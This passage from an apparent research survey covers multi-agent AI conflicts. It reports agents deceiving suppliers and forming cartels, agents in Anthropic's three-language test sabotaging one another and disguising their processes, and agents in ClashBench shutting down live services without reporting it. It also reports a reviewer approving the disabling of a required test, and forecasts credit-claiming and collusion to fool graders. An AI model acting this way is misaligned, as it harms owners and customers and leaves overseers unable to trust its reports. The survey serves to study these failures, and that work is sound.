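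Frozen subagents also can't learn to work well with other agents, for example by warning the orchestrator when its instructions make no sense. Developers have to train them as subagents to teach this, but a subagent that has learned to accept tasks from an orchestrator may be too ready to accept them from anyone. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents deferred to other agents when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI believes this was largely a result of training them to work under an orchestrator.

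### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

Training for competition can teach agents to compete in ways their developer didn't intend. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting other agents that tried to exploit it. The system card (Anthropic's report on its tests of a model) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, states that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

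The evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email, and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the worrying behaviour it had seen in earlier models. But Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, finishing with $2,992 compared with $10,937 on the highest effort setting, and $5,787 compared with $7,971 on the next highest. Anthropic says this was because Opus 4.8 fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. The training that was removed had taught useful skills as well as dishonesty.

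Anthropic's explanation covers only dishonesty in the single-business test. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, goes further and says the training led Claude to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing businesses. Anderson also says all of this disappeared when Anthropic removed the training, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models did.

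Some of the behaviour then returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, and Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals. Fable 5 nevertheless earned less than Opus 4.8 in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

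Anthropic's finding is good evidence that one kind of training contributed to dishonesty, because the company could see what it had trained the model on, but it is weaker evidence of how much that training contributed. Opus 4.8 presumably differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and a proper experiment would have trained the same model with and without the business exercises. Cartels may form without any special training. When Anthropic told each agent in a simple pricing game to maximise its own profit, the agents colluded even after they could no longer communicate directly.

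The Arena also isn't a one-owner team. Its agents run competing businesses, and a cartel harms customers but may well enrich the agent's simulated owner. The result is relevant to one-owner teams because a model's habits carry over from one task to another. A firm might use one such agent to buy parts and another to control the budget. If the buying agent has learned to invent rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, it may also invent them when requesting money from the budget agent. The Vending-Bench tests don't show whether it would, but a firm that buys a model for its negotiating skill has reason to check.

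### Rewarding contribution: a forecast

Anderson expects different problems if developers reward each agent according to how much it seems to have contributed. This is a forecast published in August 2026, not an experimental result. Anderson notes that, according to public information at the time, AI companies were training agents only as subagents, but expects the training to become more complex because teams that can handle large tasks would be so valuable.

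The forecast is that agents would learn to look good compared with other agents. They might free-ride, claim credit for work they hadn't done, or hide their work so that others couldn't take credit for it. Anderson gives the example of automated research in which every agent can see the others' changes to the code. If training reinforces whatever the agent with the best contribution did, an agent may gain by making its changes hard for the others to follow.

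How likely this is depends on how the developer measures contribution. If a judge model reads the logs and gives most of the credit to the agent that announced a result, an agent gains by announcing results, even results that other agents produced. An exact difference reward would give it nothing for the announcement, because the team would have had the result anyway. This reward would also credit an agent for sharing a tool, since the other agents would have produced less without the tool.

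Even a difference reward can encourage agents to hide their work if the developer applies it to only part of a job. Suppose A builds a tool in the morning and operates it in the afternoon, and the team's result is worth 10. If A left at noon, its colleagues would achieve 8 with good notes on the tool but only 4 without them. A developer who scores the afternoon separately would give A a difference reward of 2 if it had written the notes and 6 if it hadn't. If training also uses that reward to reinforce the morning's decisions, it teaches A to make itself hard to replace. Comparing the whole job with one in which A never took part removes this incentive, because A's tool and notes wouldn't exist in that comparison.

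Anderson argues that having another model watch for credit-claiming won't be enough while the behaviour still earns a high reward, because training will then favour agents that claim credit more subtly or collude to hide it from the grader.

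## Behavioural tests of finished models

An owner who can't see how a developer trained a model can still put several copies of it in a team and record what they do. These tests can reveal habits that matter to the owner, but they rarely show where the habits came from.

### Ten copies with one order

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested teams in which every agent had the same instruction and could help the others without losing anything. Ten copies of one model played employees of an invented company. Each started with its own share of the company's 100 pieces of information, such as a sales figure or a department's budget, and always had two tasks to do. Each task needed four particular pieces, most of which other agents held, and a public directory showed which agent had each piece.

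The game lasted 20 rounds. In each round, an agent could ask for pieces, send pieces and hand in finished tasks, as many times as it liked. Messages carried no penalty, and an agent kept a copy of any piece it sent. Each finished task earned $10,000 of imaginary revenue for the agent that handed it in. Sending a piece therefore didn't change the sender's own revenue, but it helped raise the total. Every agent had instructions to maximise that total and cooperate.

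The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy finished 204 on average, slightly more than estimated, because copies of the pieces spread and agents sometimes already had what they needed.

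Yadav and colleagues tested eight models available in 2025, running each five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the 204-task maximum. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but the company's more capable o3 reached only 17%. The models' results hardly correlated with their positions in a popular ranking of general ability, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

### Unwilling or unable

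A team could do badly here because its agents won't share or because they can't organise the work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and hand in their tasks. In the other, the system answered all the requests, and the agents only had to make them and hand in their tasks. An agent that can do the work but won't share should do badly in the first version and well in the second.

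| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

(All figures are shares of the 204-task ceiling.)

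o3 fits the description of a capable agent that won't share. In the normal game it answered about 60% of requests, which may sound fairly helpful. But a task needs four pieces. If each request had a 60% chance of an answer, all four pieces would arrive at the first attempt only 13% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem, since it shares readily but is bad at asking for what it needs.

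Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but this is less convincing. In the normal game, it answered 95% of requests and reached 50% of the ceiling. When the system made the requests, it reached only 17% of the ceiling. Automating the requests shouldn't make an agent less willing to answer them. The system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many messages badly.

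The agents' private notes support this distinction between the two models. Each agent wrote down its reasoning before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 0.1% of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. o3 used market terms such as "trade" and "leverage" about 27 times per 1,000 words, although the game had no market. In one note, o3 wrote, "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip."

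Some of o3's apparent unwillingness to share may come from misreading the rules. Another of its notes reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents keep any piece they send, so o3 had no need to hold anything back. But the instructions describe sending as a way to "transfer" information, which could be read as giving it up. Each piece also came with a number labelled as its value. The sender only had to copy this number correctly, but in the note about the bargaining chip, o3 seems to treat it as a price. If o3 misunderstood these points, clearer rules would make it appear less unwilling.

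### Three changes to the prompt

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first spelled out the best policy in three steps. The second paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared. The third hid the agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes.

| Model | Normal game | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Less information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
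| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. No training took place during the game, so the bonus affected o3 only as information in the prompt.

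Yadav and colleagues conclude that spelling out the steps helps models that lack skill, while a bonus helps models that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this conclusion, but GPT-5-mini, which they also class as unwilling, gained more from the steps than from the bonus. One of the steps was to answer requests, so the steps addressed willingness as well as skill. GPT-5-mini apparently did much better when told directly to share than when it had to infer this from a general order.

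The third remedy matters because the normal game may have suggested a contest. Every agent saw a "Revenue Board" that listed what each of the ten had earned and marked that agent's own line. Hiding the board and the other information clearly helped o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, but o3 improved only from 34 tasks to 42, which is within the margin of error, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse. The remedy hid three things at once, so the board's own effect is unknown. A version that showed only the team's total would better test what copies do when nothing suggests rivalry.

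### Newer models as teammates

The models in that experiment are now well behind the best. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant newer test in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. They put 19 models through 240 tasks in small teams, where one teammate followed a script that created a problem. To separate teamwork from skill, they counted only tasks that a model could solve alone when it had all the facts.

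The five leading models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, passed 88% of the tests on sharing and seeking information. Seven models with downloadable weights averaged 30%. In these tests, a teammate held the decisive fact without realising that it mattered, and the model had to draw it out. This differs from the free-sharing game, but the results suggest that the best models have become fairly good at getting information to where the team needs it.

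Leading models passed 73% of the tests on taking initiative, in which nobody asked the model to help. In one test, a supplier told a purchasing team that prices would rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave had a large order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue and placed the order early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same notice four times and protected only its own orders. It never opened the queue that contained its colleague's order, so the result doesn't show that it was selfish. In another task, Opus corrected a dangerous mistake in a colleague's surgery list, while Astra never looked at the list.

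In a closer study of six models, Wu and colleagues found that in 88 of 91 failures the agent hadn't noticed that help was needed. When it did notice, it helped in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days but only 72% on busy ones. Most of these failures therefore look like lapses of attention, which could happen in a team with no conflict of interest.

When interests clashed, the leading models tended to give in. In the negotiation tests, the model divided supplies with a teammate and was told to seek the highest combined score. With an ordinary teammate, it found the best division 84% of the time. When the teammate pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to walk away, the model accepted a worse offer in 81% of runs. The loss was usually small, and these deals still averaged 95% of the best combined score.

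Giving in to teammates does more harm when the agent's job is to refuse bad requests. In a software task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it approved in only 8%, so the pressure mattered more than group size. Three other leading models never approved. A reviewer that yields like this harms the owner as much as one that colludes with the coders, even though it gains nothing by agreeing.

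Copies with one clear shared goal can work together very well. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes how four agents won the video game after exchanging 229 messages. Their instructions asked for reusable tools, shared notes and honest reports but didn't assign roles or explain how to cooperate. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a fault in their software and told them how to avoid it. All four then used the workaround, which appeared in 655 of their programs. One successful run isn't enough to estimate how often such teams fail, but it shows that today's copies don't always treat one another as rivals.

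### Three copies, three languages

Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The copies had no shared goal, and at first none knew about the others. Each worked on its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran the program, which was in Python. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the models soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, ran scripts that kept stopping the others' processes, and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's. A Mythos Preview agent worried that cutting off the others' access might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

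Anthropic sorted the runs by outcome: one agent won by force, the others gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the fight was still going on after four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end in that time. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually ended the fight within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

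Agents that end in a truce may have behaved badly earlier. In some runs, a Mythos agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access. If the program served real customers, the owner would also care about what happened before the truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster.

A truce may also fail to suit the owner. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed a "bake-off", a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and warned itself not to appear to be choosing the measure for its own benefit. The agents for Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and abandoned their orders. But the contest measured only speed, and the owner may have cared about something else.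 An owner whose staff knew only Go, for example, would have had good reason to want Go.

Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use, but its report gives no figure for how often such clashes occur.

### Damage without a rival

Agents also do damage when nobody is working against them. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a single agent a task that needed something already in use, such as a graphics processor, a locked file or a meeting room. An ordinary program or somebody's booking held the resource. The researchers built 268 cases and checked that in each one the new task failed while the resource was in use and succeeded once it was free. They tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

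In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and broke the existing task. In 31.9% of those runs, its final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. GPT-5.5, told to start a training job, shut down a live service that was using the processor and reported only that training was running. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to book its room for a client.

An instruction to leave existing tasks alone made this less common but didn't stop it. Permission to stop local processes made it more common. (The 44.5% isn't an estimate for everyday work, because Xie and colleagues chose only cases where the existing task really was in the way.)

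In the case of the cancelled meeting, the agent had a task to finish and enough access to remove the obstacle. It faced no competitor and had no score to compare with a rival's. This helps explain how the fight over the three languages began, with each copy removing whatever undid its work. It doesn't fully explain the disguises and counterattacks that followed, because those require an opponent that fights back.

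Other simulations suggest that agents seldom go out of their way to cause harm. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents earned energy by doing jobs and could give up a chance to earn to hurt a competitor. They rarely did, but they gave advice that would lead others into collisions more often in the competitive version.

Some agents disclose a conflict as soon as they see it. *EnactToM* (2026) gave agents a shared goal, such as leaving a fridge open, and a private goal that contradicted it. In one example, an agent announced it would close the fridge and then did so. In another, two agents revealed their conflicting goals in their first messages. The benchmark counts both as failures of strategic reasoning because the agents gave away information that others could use to block them, but for someone who owns all the agents, disclosure is the right response.

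### A flooded queue

When agents share a scarce resource, each can make matters worse by doing what seems sensible from its own position. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

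Suppose the system accepts one job per second, picking at random among the requests that arrive. If ten agents each send one request a second, each gets a tenth of the accepted jobs on average. If one of them sends 30 a second instead, it makes 30 of the 39 requests and gets about 77% of the accepted jobs. If all ten do this, each is back to a tenth, but the system now has to handle 300 requests a second to accept one job. If handling requests takes up capacity, every agent gets fewer jobs accepted than before.

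Whether this is a conflict of interest depends on what each agent wanted. If the agents cared only about the total number of jobs, they would have no reason to crowd one another out and could fix the problem by agreeing to ask less often, but if each wanted its own jobs to go through, it would still have a reason to break the agreement. Anthropic mainly blames the copies' tendency to make the same choices. It saw the same tendency in a repeated game, where copies that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined everyone's score.

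Taking a colleague's share isn't always bad for the team. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents stopped or changed colleagues' computing jobs without consent, yet runs with such interference usually scored higher. But a single greedy agent can do serious harm when a shared resource has to renew itself. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents drawing on such a resource. Cooperative groups always survived all 12 rounds. When the researchers deliberately introduced various kinds of uncooperative behaviour, the system could collapse within one to seven rounds. The experiment measures how much damage this behaviour does, not how likely it is to arise.

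### Games with separate payoffs

Experimenters often study this kind of temptation with a public-goods game. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members of the group. An agent's payoff was

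(20 − c) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / N,

where c is its own contribution and N is the size of the group. In a group of seven, a token in the pot brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20.

Each round, the agents chose how many tokens to contribute and whether to join a group that allowed members to reward or punish one another or a group that didn't. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave five or fewer in 69% of cases. Its stated reason was that, without punishment, giving nothing would maximise its own payoff, although the researchers had deliberately given it no goal.

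Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason may make it less cooperative. But all their reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the cause could have been something else in that company's training. Two of the models had only one run each, and o3-mini, at a medium level of reasoning, always gave more than five tokens.

Later work makes reasoning look less important. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four one-off games and told each to maximise its own points. Recent models almost always took the selfish option, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But it kept its money about 80% of the time in the public-goods game, though it had never been a free-rider in the earlier game with seven copies. The two games' rules differed in several ways, but the instruction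 to maximise its own points is an obvious possible cause.

When Tewolde and colleagues let the agents sign contracts that moved points between them, the groups recovered about 80% of the possible gains from cooperation. Handing decisions to a mediator recovered about 70%. It would be simpler for an owner not to tell the agents to maximise their own points.

How much a model cooperates also seems to depend heavily on who developed it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer predicted cooperation better than size, reasoning or model generation did.

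Cooperation rates also changed from one generation to the next. Google's rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso reports that OpenAI's fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but model size may explain part of that fall, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

A model's average cooperation rate doesn't show when it cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round of ten, but never in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. An owner who had seen only the first nine rounds would have wrongly expected it to keep cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds.

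It is unclear how far behaviour in games carries over to work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that it carries over for teams doing scientific work, but in the Avalon-M1 training experiment, behaviour in games and behaviour at work were not reliably related.

### Debates with one survivor

Debates among agents show that a prompt can make cooperating agents compete. Developers use debates to improve answers, assuming that the agents will correct one another's mistakes. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) compared ordinary debates with a version in which only one agent could win. In that version, the agents read in their prompt that the losing agent would "receive no benefits" and that the organisers would remove it from the platform. The four debaters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

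Another model scored the debaters for flattery, alarmist language, boasting and attacks on opponents. On open research questions, the combined score rose from 0.25 in ordinary debates to 1.15 under threat, and on persuasive essays it rose from 0.27 to 1.18. It rose only from 0.07 to 0.19 on questions with a definite answer, where boasting is less likely to win because the answer can be checked.

The quality of the work also fell under threat. The measured accuracy of claims in the persuasive essays averaged 0.50 in ordinary debates and 0.26 under threat. The share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 15% to 81%. On questions with a definite answer, accuracy fell only from 24% to 20%.

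A neutral judge that commented on each round reduced the boasting and attacks. It lowered the score on persuasive essays from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised the accuracy of the claims to 0.36. But with the judge present, the debaters correctly answered only 10% of the questions with definite answers, perhaps because they converged too early. Competitive behaviour also declined overall when the agents voted on which proposal was worst, but as agents dropped out, the rest increasingly used their votes to blame opponents and save themselves. Other methods that let agents rate one another's contributions may have the same problem.

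### Rivalry, eagerness or role-play

At least three things could explain why agents with the same owner harm one another. Their training may have taught them to compete. They may be too focused on finishing their immediate task. Or they may be acting as rivals because the scenario presents them that way.

The debates strongly support the role-play explanation, because Ma and colleagues found that the same models hardly competed without the threat of removal. One of those models was o3, the hardest bargainer in the free-sharing game, so o3 doesn't seem to compete in every setting. The revenue board and the numbers labelled as values in that game may have encouraged it to compete there. The behaviour can do harm even if it is role-play, since a firm that tells two coding agents it will keep only the better one has written much the same prompt.

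Prompts can't be the whole explanation, because different models respond to the same prompt differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the same revenue board as o3 but shared freely. When Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 received the same clashing orders, one usually kept fighting while the other nearly always made peace. Affonso's comparison of developers also supports this. Training evidently affects how a model interprets a situation and what it does next, but these tests can't show which part of the training was responsible.

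Eagerness to finish the task best explains the damage in *ClashBench*, where the prompt mentions no rival and the obstacle may be just a program or a booking. It also fits the agents in *The Energy Society*, which rarely gave up earnings just to hurt others. It fits o3's refusals less well, because withholding a piece didn't help o3 finish its own tasks. o3 must have either mistakenly believed that withholding would help or had some habit of bargaining.

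In mid-2026, models often broke an existing task to finish their own, yet a few months later leading models gave in to a teammate who pushed. Those were different models, so the difference could be progress, or it could be that models give more consideration to a teammate who argues than to a program that can't. Xie and colleagues' cases could settle this if run twice on the newest models, once with a silent program holding the resource and once with another agent that objects.

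## Measurements on systems built from separately trained or bought-in models

Most of the tests so far used copies of one model. Many firms instead build systems from parts that different teams or companies trained, and each part has its own test to pass. Engineers have measured how parts that work well separately can work poorly together, and how well a buyer can check that a bought-in part is what the supplier claims.

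### When a better part makes the whole worse

A developer can make a system worse by replacing one of its models with another that scores better on its own test. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement if a model that uses the new model's output does worse even after being retrained on that output.

They demonstrated it with a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. The first model compares images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the images. Near objects shift more than far ones. A fixed formula converts a disparity of d into a depth of C/d, where C depends on the cameras, and two other models use these depths to find cars and pedestrians.

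Wu and colleagues trained the first model in two ways, once to minimise errors in depth and once to minimise errors in disparity. Training on depth penalises the same disparity error much more heavily when the object is distant. Suppose C is 400. A car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a one-pixel error misplaces it by about 0.26 metres. A car 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, and the same error misplaces it by 4.4 metres.

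The test for the first model was its average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 with depth training to 1.21 with disparity training. By that test the second version was an improvement, but most of the detectors that relied on it got worse. (The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.)

| Task and detector | Trained on depth | Trained on disparity |
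|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET, trained on nearby people only | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Most of the cars were far away, where the new version was less accurate. The loss was only about one point, but it appeared with both detectors, and again when Wu and colleagues scored the detectors on a bird's-eye view.

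The pedestrian result has a different cause. The test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate, so the detectors should have improved. But their training examples also included distant people, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have impaired what P-RCNN learned about the shape of a person. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant people from the training examples, the new version helped both detectors, although P-RCNN's score of 34.2 was still about the same as its original 34.4.

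The first model's training target favoured accuracy at short range over accuracy at long range, but the owner needed long-range accuracy to find cars. That fits the definition of a conflict of interest used here, although nothing in the system resembles a motive. For pedestrians, the first model served the owner better than before, and the problem was how the detector learned. Both cases appeared as a drop in the detector's score, and it took an extra experiment to tell them apart.

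Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose an estimating agent overstates every cost by 20%, and a budget agent has learned to cut every estimate by a sixth. A job that costs $100 gets an estimate of $120 and a budget of $100. If a new estimating agent is exactly right, the job gets only $83. Retraining the budget agent would fix this, but a firm that rents the agent usually can't retrain it. (Wu and colleagues construct a case that retraining can't fix, because the first model's mistakes contained information that the next model needed.)

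Checking each change separately may not reveal a problem that the changes cause together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting fake medical images that revised itself while in use. In one round it accepted seven changes, each of them safe alone. Together they left it recognising 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and it didn't recover in the next ten rounds.

### Effects that travel through the outside world

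Two models can disturb each other without exchanging any data. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes two examples of such hidden feedback loops. In the first, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. If the first system changes what it shows, visitors click on different things, and the second system learns from those clicks. In the second example, the trading models of two investment companies affect each other through share prices, so a bug in one company's model can change what the other buys.

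These warnings came from experience and did not include measurements of how much harm the loops do. A team that looks at only one of the systems would see that system's results drift and have no obvious reason to suspect the other.

### Two programs adjusting one mobile network

Mobile networks are the most developed engineering case. Open RAN is a set of standards that lets an operator combine radio equipment and software from several vendors. The operator can install small control programs, called xApps, that adjust the network's settings at intervals of ten milliseconds to one second. One operator owns the network, but a different vendor may have trained each program.

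Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *PACIFISTA*, ran two such programs on a test network that imitated part of Rome. The network had 50 blocks of radio capacity to share among its users. One program tried to give video-type traffic as much throughput as possible, and the other tried to save energy by using few blocks. Running together, each kept overriding the other and the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput fell by about half compared with the first program alone, and the network used more blocks than under the energy saver alone. The operator got neither fast service nor low energy use. (Elsewhere the paper gives a loss of 32% for what appears to be the same pair.)

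The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the standards, sorts such conflicts by how they arise. In a direct conflict, both programs control the same setting, as here. In an indirect conflict, they control different settings that affect each other or the same result, and engineers can observe the connection. For example, one program moves users to a neighbouring cell while another switches that cell off to save energy. An implicit conflict is similar, except that engineers cannot observe the connection directly and have to infer it from data.

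To predict trouble before installing two programs together, Brach del Prever and colleagues run each one alone in a test network and record how often it chooses each setting and what results follow. Let F₁(x) be the share of the time that the first program allocates x blocks or fewer, and F₂(x) the same for the second. One measure of their difference is the largest gap between F₁ and F₂. Another takes account of the whole area between the two curves:

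INT = √[ (1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx ],

where L is the range of x. Suppose one program always allocates 30 blocks and the other always 31. The largest gap is 1, its highest possible value, although the programs almost agree. Over a range of 50 blocks, INT is only √(1/50), or about 0.14. If they allocated 5 and 45 blocks, the largest gap would still be 1, but INT would be about 0.89. The first measure therefore works well for detecting a conflict, and the second for judging how serious it is.

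The measures tracked the damage. Two programs with a severity score of 0.21 (an average of INT for throughput and for waiting data) reduced throughput by 16% when they ran together, compared with 32% for a pair that scored 0.59. But a difference in settings isn't always harmful. The most dissimilar pair also gave very different shares of capacity to urgent messages, yet the amount of data waiting to go out hardly differed, because even the smaller share was enough. Severity also depends on demand. When few people are using the network, a program that seeks high throughput doesn't need many blocks, so it may not conflict with the energy saver.

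The programs that clashed in these experiments were scripted stand-ins. Every quarter of a second, each drew a random allocation around a fixed average, regardless of network conditions. The experiments therefore measure the damage that opposed programs do, but can't show how often training produces such programs. Brach del Prever and colleagues also profiled three programs trained by reinforcement learning with the same goal, which differed much less. Still, two of them had an INT of 0.13 for throughput, the same as the scripted pair that lost 16%, so a shared goal may not prevent all interference.

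*Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) continues this work with trained programs. It also lists other approaches, including training the programs as a team. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that team training requires coordination during training, which is hard to arrange when each vendor trains its program separately.

The conflict arises because the operator wants both speed and low energy bills but has given each program only one of these targets. Neither vendor gains anything when the programs work against each other.

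### Charging by the token

Renting a model brings in a supplier with its own interests. Suppliers usually charge a fixed price per token, and the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might write "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", but the supplier could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge twice as much. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a hidden-action problem, because the supplier sees how the model produced the text, while the customer sees only the text and the bill.

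Competition can increase a supplier's temptation to overreport tokens. A supplier that advertises a per-token price 20% below an honest rival's and reports 25% more tokens earns as much per answer as the rival (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and it also attracts customers who compare advertised prices.

If suppliers had to publish the probability of each token, customers could challenge splits the model would never have produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split would then be NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest supplier doesn't need the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple algorithm that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is still plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't.

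On 600 prompts, this trick raised the number of billable tokens for a small Llama model by up to 11.2% when sampling was loose, meaning the model could choose from nearly all possible tokens. With tighter settings, the gain was 1.8% or 0.28%. The trick worked only at high "temperatures", settings that make the output more varied and are used for creative writing, so a supplier would probably gain less from a team of coding agents.

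The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. If a bill is the sum of its tokens' prices, and a supplier must never earn more by reporting a different split of the text from the one the model produced, then every split must cost the same. That includes the split into single characters, so the bill must equal the sum of the characters' prices. This removes the gain from misreporting tokens, but a supplier still earns more from a model that writes a page where a paragraph would do.

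Reasoning models give suppliers more room to overcharge because customers pay for text they can't see. *CoIn* (2025) notes that these hidden tokens often far outnumber the visible ones, and proposes that a trusted third party check the count and whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) raises the same concern about agent services that hide their intermediate steps and could charge for unnecessary calls. Padding costs more in a team because agents read one another's output. If a subagent pads its report by 1,000 tokens and four other agents read it, the owner pays for 1,000 extra tokens of writing and 4,000 of reading.

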